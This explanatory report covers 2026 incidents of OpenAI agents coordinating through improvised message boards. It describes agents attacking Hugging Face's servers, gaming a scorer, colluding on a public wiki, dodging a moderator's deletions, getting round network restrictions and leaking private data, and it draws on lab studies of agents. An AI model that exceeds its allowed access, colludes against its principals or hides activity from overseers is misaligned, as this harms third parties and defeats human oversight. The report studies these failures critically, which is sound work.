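Early on July 11, about 19 hours after posting the credentials, the same agent obtained data that Hugging Face's servers should have kept private. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds of agents then switched to the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during this period, the share taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

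METR counts about 700 attackers, or 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the board. This share is lower than 90% because more than half of the agents were not active during the main rush to join. The count of attackers includes agents that only did preparatory work, such as looking for exposed credentials.

The credentials were available to everyone on the board from July 10, but most agents joined only after somebody had shown that an attack could work. This fits the theory of complex contagion, since the second agent's report provided independent confirmation and each agent could see on the public board that others were joining. However, the news that an attack could work may have attracted agents simply because it was more useful than a list of passwords. The transcripts cover a single course of events, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

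A few agents did much of the organising. The board's founder passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. While it was active, this successor sent about 10% of the work assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. This is the closest the case comes to a test of removing hubs. But the drop might have happened even if the coordinators had kept running, because many ordinary participants also stopped and the attack had produced little that helped the agents with their tasks.

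### Why agents joined and why a few refused

METR had its analysis agents label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored | 97 |
| A solution or records from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
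| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason was to learn about the scoring for about 60 of them, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully.

The agents' interest in scoring came from a mistake. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject such answers, so they spent days trying to fool it. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have just submitted the answers. As with the imaginary contact list in the AI Village, agents adopted a false belief and based a large joint project on it.

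OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions and treats the attack as an attempt to steal them. METR says the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer. The difference matters for access limits because protecting only the answer key would not have removed the agents' motive to seek information about the scorer.

Many agents also acted against their own interests to help the group. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but could give others useful information. One agent agreed to such an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent then appears to have gone ahead. This goes further than the cooperation in the pricing markets, where each seller also profited from keeping prices high.

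Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were already taking part. Only one agent in METR's account refused entirely, describing the activity as malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials.

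Agents could also restrain each other through the board. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents for their consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving access. The first agent dropped the idea.

None of the agents alerted a human. METR's search found between three and six that briefly considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, others saw no easy way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

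### What agents could learn from earlier agents through training

A model keeps what it learned from using a message board even after the board is erased. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If agents score higher by getting answers from one another, later versions of the model may look for similar opportunities, even if they never see the old messages.

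OpenAI says that agents running on its main research model set up the July board, and that this model was trained while the earlier board existed. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on this model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

OpenAI normally trains its models to cooperate through an official messaging tool. It believes that some models generalised from this and began to use improvised channels when the tool wasn't available. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example, based on what it observed, in which an agent writes its answer to question 12 on a shared page and asks whether anyone has the answer to question 19.

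OpenAI reviewed the model's written reasoning from one training run to see how common this was. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't meant to have, rose sharply. The model also became more likely to probe systems outside its task. In some of the cases OpenAI describes, this helped an agent complete its task, so training rewarded the probing.

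This supports the idea that training passed on a habit, but it doesn't show how much the early board contributed. A model might learn from other tasks to use improvised channels, or invent them when it needs help. The founder of the July board seems to have worked out the idea gradually. It first tried to use the store to cheat on its own, and asked other agents for help only about seven hours after discovering that it could write there. This would fit a general tendency to seek out other agents better than a specific memory of the old board.

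A proper test would compare two copies of the model, one trained with access to a board and one trained without it. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents isn't a substitute for this comparison, because METR doesn't report how many agents of each model OpenAI launched.

If training did pass on the habit, access rules for the store could not have removed it by July. OpenAI would have had to block the board during training, avoid rewarding its use, or stop using the affected model. It took the last option on July 25, when it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

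### Incomplete isolation or the models' dispositions

One explanation of the incident is that OpenAI didn't isolate the agents properly. They had separate computing environments but shared a store that they could all write to. If each agent had had its own store, this board could not have existed, whatever the model had learned. OpenAI accepts much of this and says it is isolating, restricting or replacing services that its agents share, with independent network controls in case one layer fails.

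Alternatively, the models' dispositions may have mattered more than the shared store. Agents can share a store without attacking another company, yet more than 90% of those active at the time joined in, even though many recognised that the attack was out of bounds. OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals.

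OpenAI's main evidence that the models' set-up mattered comes from an evaluation it created after the incident, which measured how often agents taking ExploitGym tried to compromise infrastructure outside their task. In preliminary experiments, this rate could drop to less than 1% of its baseline when the agents ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for its coding product, instead of the simpler instructions it uses to test research models.

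The reduction is large, but the report gives only a relative figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of agents made such attempts in the research set-up and 0.1% in the production one. That would still be 20 agents out of 20,000, and a single agent started the main board in July. The other agents might have been much less willing to follow in the production set-up, but the published result doesn't show this, because it covers attempts to compromise infrastructure rather than decisions to join an already busy board. The two set-ups also differ in both software and instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

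The two explanations are compatible. Incomplete isolation made the board possible, and the models' dispositions and the impossible tasks help explain how agents used it. The July reset can't show which mattered more, because OpenAI left a shared store in place and kept running a model that had trained alongside the old board. Separating the agents would have been the more dependable way to prevent this board, since it doesn't require predicting how a model will behave, but OpenAI had believed the agents were already separated.

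OpenAI also plans to use new training environments to teach its models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels, according to *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026). An agent trained this way could still read the board but would be less likely to accept an assignment from it. The training might do less against agents that join on their own initiative, since only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample joined because of an assignment.

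Such training may have side effects. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that an agent had written but never run scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects, but isn't certain, that the behaviour was connected with training models to resist prompt injection. That training also teaches models to be wary of instructions from unapproved sources.

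### What came to light later

Some of the warning signs were clearer than OpenAI's August report suggested. In September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, had found evidence that OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face accounts as early as May 13 and used them to send unusual files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the activity looked like a search for weaknesses but found no sign that it led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May 13 event and had privately notified Hugging Face of the new findings.

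Agents also began to find one another's notes on May 13. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the probing then could have prevented the July attack. This is plausible, since OpenAI could have separated the agents before the board grew and the model trained alongside it any longer. But OpenAI staff noticed the board twice before July and let the work continue, so earlier detection would have helped only if OpenAI had acted on it.

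More incidents followed, which makes it harder to treat July as a one-off. In September, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure framework. A month later, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these cases critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Outside researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a public wiki.

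In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that his office describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents and accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The figure of 80 doesn't show how many incidents involved agents sharing information, so it can't be used to estimate how often boards like this one form.

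METR's agreement excluded the role of training, but outside researchers may soon be able to examine it. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has started a pilot programme that will give METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce access to training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. Apollo Research will look for signs of sabotage and hidden behaviour, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance. OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

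## Other observations of running agents: a public wiki, a live laboratory and a social network

METR's team could read the agents' written reasoning for most of the Hugging Face attack, but outsiders have only the public posts from another message board that OpenAI's agents used in May and June 2026. In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues (2026) found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

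The agents posted under about 3,700 names they chose themselves, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki that people had edited only about 20 times in ten years. The agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it, but they found a way to edit the wiki using only their permission to read pages. An administrator drawing up their access table would have listed every website as read-only, so the marking procedure would have found no path from one agent to another.

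### Why other agents' answers were useful

The agents had to look up statistics online in several rounds, usually five. In one task, an agent had almost 16 minutes to answer the first question. It then waited about 43 minutes without knowing the next question, and had 65 seconds to answer it. But many agents received questions that others had already answered. If an earlier agent had posted the second question, a later one could work on it for the whole wait, about 40 times as long as the 65 seconds it would otherwise have had.

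The agents asked one another for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around their restrictions. This counts as collusion under the definition used here because it served the agents' assigned goals against their principal's wishes.

The agents first wrote to DseWiki on May 24, and at first they mostly posted lists of links. On June 16 they started to message one another directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They made about 17,000 edits in total, so they must have averaged fewer than 200 a day before June 16, compared with almost 1,900 a day in that week. The cause of the increase isn't clear from the logs. News of the wiki may have spread among the agents, but OpenAI may also have launched more of them or changed their tasks.

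It is also unclear how so many agents found the same obscure site. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) suggests that the model may have learned about the wiki in training. This is a guess, but if it is right, almost every new agent knew the wiki's location from the start, and limits on messages between agents could not have changed that.

On June 20, one agent posted a technique for getting around OpenAI's network restrictions. Fourteen minutes later, another agent reported that it had used the technique successfully. The experiments on leaked secrets recorded only disclosure, but here an agent seems to have acted on what it read. The logs contain both posts, but the only evidence that the technique worked is the second agent's report.

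This record is not enough to calculate how widely information spread among the agents, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents had these tasks, one agent could use several names, and an agent that only read the wiki left no name. Many agents may have read it. In June the wiki received about 381,000 page requests from addresses that OpenAI lists for its web-browsing tool, many times the number of edits.

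### Deleting pages and stopping the agents

A volunteer moderator removed the agents' posts on June 2, according to Willison, but the agents continued. On June 19, one of them noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It posted a warning and the name of a backup page, which began with "ZZZ" so that the moderator would delete that page last.

Deleting pages by hand was unlikely to work. Another agent with the same question could read a post within minutes, and deleting the post after that would not undo the sharing. The moderator also could not change the agents' tasks or their access to the wiki. OpenAI's erasure of its package store in July had the same weakness.

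The edits stopped abruptly on June 22, after the agents had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days. The only later edits were on July 1 and 2. The wiki's first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI were on June 21, and Von Arx and colleagues infer that people at OpenAI found the board and stopped the agents.

The timing supports the claim that OpenAI intervened, but a batch of training or testing that happened to end that day would have left the same record. If OpenAI did intervene, the logs don't show whether it ended the runs, blocked the wiki or changed the tasks. Only blocking the wiki while the agents kept working would have tested whether closing a channel is enough.

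Blocking one wiki might not have achieved much. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents from the same group exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. They also made almost 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built.

Some information leaked as a trace, in the sense used earlier, without any sign that an agent was trying to communicate. Agents requested one Vanderbilt University web page tens of thousands of times, writing their database queries, including someone's access key, into a log that anyone could read.

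### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI acknowledged the incident on September 5, after Reuters had reported it. In the statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full, the company refers to "our agents" and says they wrote to several internet sites. That settles who ran them, but leaves other questions open:

| | In the wiki's logs | Inferred by Von Arx and colleagues | In OpenAI's statement |
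|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | Names that mention OpenAI; edits almost all from Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI, internally | Confirmed as OpenAI's agents |
| Why they posted | Questions, answers and techniques | To gain an unintended advantage on a timed task | An instance of "misalignment" |
| Why they stopped | Visits from OpenAI-linked addresses the day before | OpenAI probably intervened | Not addressed |

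The statement also omits the date OpenAI learned of the wiki, as Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Reuters' unnamed sources said officials had known for weeks and some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when.

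*OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in The Indian Express, describes an April 2026 case, one of six that OpenAI disclosed in September. OpenAI asked a group of agents to complete a workbook together using only local files. They struggled to pass files to one another, so one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link.

In that case OpenAI wanted the agents to cooperate and objected only to how they did it. A working file-sharing tool might have prevented the upload, whereas on the wiki the sharing itself defeated the purpose of the task.

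### Agents with email, chat and lasting memory

The wiki's logs don't show what the agents knew before they posted, but in a laboratory, researchers can give an agent a secret and then ask for it. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, files, memory that lasted between conversations, and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

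One agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox for a fictional owner. A researcher who wasn't the owner asked for the social security number in an email, and Jarvis refused. But when he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the social security number, a bank account number and medical details.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, official identifiers almost never leaked. Jarvis's behaviour suggests one reason to be careful with that result: a model may recognise a request for a sensitive number and still hand over a document that contains the number. A label-based system such as FIDES would treat requests for the number and for the document alike.

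Another agent, Ash, gave a researcher a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be short of time and accused it of a privacy breach. Most of the emails had nothing to do with him. When he asked for their contents, Ash sent the text of nine unrelated ones.

Ash also agreed to keep a fictional password secret for a woman who was not its owner, but then revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was. She asked Ash to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with her approval it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

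The next day the owner asked Ash to write a post summarising what had happened, and Ash published one on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Another agent then added Ash to a list of "arrests" for stealing the password. The story had reached an agent outside the laboratory and become less accurate, but the password stayed secret.

To test how agents exchange messages, one researcher also told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's posts with comments and further questions. Over about an hour, the agents designed a protocol for working together and saved it as a reusable skill. Flux also set up a background job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash. The cooperation was harmless, but it shows that agents can create a lasting communication channel that nobody planned.

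An earlier exchange between two agents had looked even more independent, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. Before this was discovered, the agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and the owner panicked and shut one down. These agents rarely acted on their own initiative, even when told to, and the researchers started most of what they did.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and don't estimate how often they occur. Their results are also of little help in judging how well access limits work, because the agents had few limits. The researchers deliberately let untrusted people contact the agents directly, which the makers of OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, advise against.

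### How much agents influence one another on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in communities organized by topic. Its homepage, reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. On those figures, at least about 1.3 million agents had never written a post.

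Researchers disagree about how much the active agents affect one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that the agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, and that their posts then drifted from the personalities they had declared. They also adopted each community's customs and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in later replies, although agents usually left arguments before they escalated.

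Some of this may not be influence. A divisive topic could provoke hostile posts both early and late in a discussion, even if no agent reacted to the others.

*Form Without Function* (2026) gives a more sceptical account. It reports that engagement is largely automated, votes carry little information and agents hardly ever argue. The two studies are at least partly compatible, since an agent could respond to upvotes that other agents gave automatically.

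There is less evidence about how far content travels. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. If upvotes reflect attention, most posts reach very few agents. It also cites a study that found language encouraging some action in 18.4% of posts, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone followed that encouragement. *Form Without Function* reports that information seldom spread beyond the platform.

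*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) warns that many agents reacting separately to the same prominent post can look like a social group. Agents that answer the post without reading the other replies learn nothing from those replies.

It is uncertain how much of the content on Moltbook comes from people. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as having no human users in the loop. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that it limits direct human participation "at the interface level". An owner can still tell an agent what to write about. Ash, for example, wrote its own account of the deleted email, but only because its owner had asked for a post. A count of posts typed by people would miss this influence.

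Moltbook also offers some evidence on rules. *Form Without Function* found that hard constraints changed agents' behaviour overnight, while agents largely ignored softer guidance. Similarly, in the pricing experiment, fines reduced market division far more than a written ban did. But the behaviour that changed on Moltbook was simpler, such as how much agents posted and how much of it was spam.

Moltbook gave far more agents an open channel than DseWiki did, yet its agents seem to have used one another's information much less. The most likely reason is that the wiki's agents were answering the same questions, whereas Moltbook's agents mostly had unrelated jobs and little to gain from one another's posts. The two groups also ran on different models with different instructions, so this comparison can't prove that shared tasks caused the difference.

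### Which cases come to light

One case shows that agents can turn a read-only connection into a message board, but estimating how often they do so would take many more cases, and the public record is a poor sample. After the Hugging Face attack, Von Arx and colleagues searched the internet for agents, concentrating on the kinds of website that such agents might be able to edit. They could find only groups that had left public text, so their search would have missed agents that stayed isolated.

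In an invented example, a laboratory runs 1,000 batches of agents and message boards form in ten of them. If outsiders discover half of the boards, the public learns of five boards and nothing about the other 995 batches. The public would learn the same if the laboratory had run only ten batches, boards had formed in all of them, and outsiders had again discovered half.

Uneventful cases do occasionally get reported. After the wiki came to light, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites for OpenAI's agents. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) describes unapproved edits by agents, almost all in test areas, and notes that agents that were probably OpenAI's had kept about their tasks in a public note-taking tool. But the foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate.

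So agents don't always turn a place where they can write into a message board, or at least not into one that investigators can recognise. It isn't clear why. Agents may have needed Wikimedia's sites mainly for data, or found it easier to communicate elsewhere.

OpenAI has the records that outsiders lack. It has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, and expects to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. The review looks for unrequested activity on outside systems, so it may show how many boards there were. To work out how often agents write to one another, OpenAI would also have to count the runs in which agents had similar tasks and the same access but never did so. To learn whether access limits help, it would have to compare those runs with others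 in which agents had similar tasks but less access.
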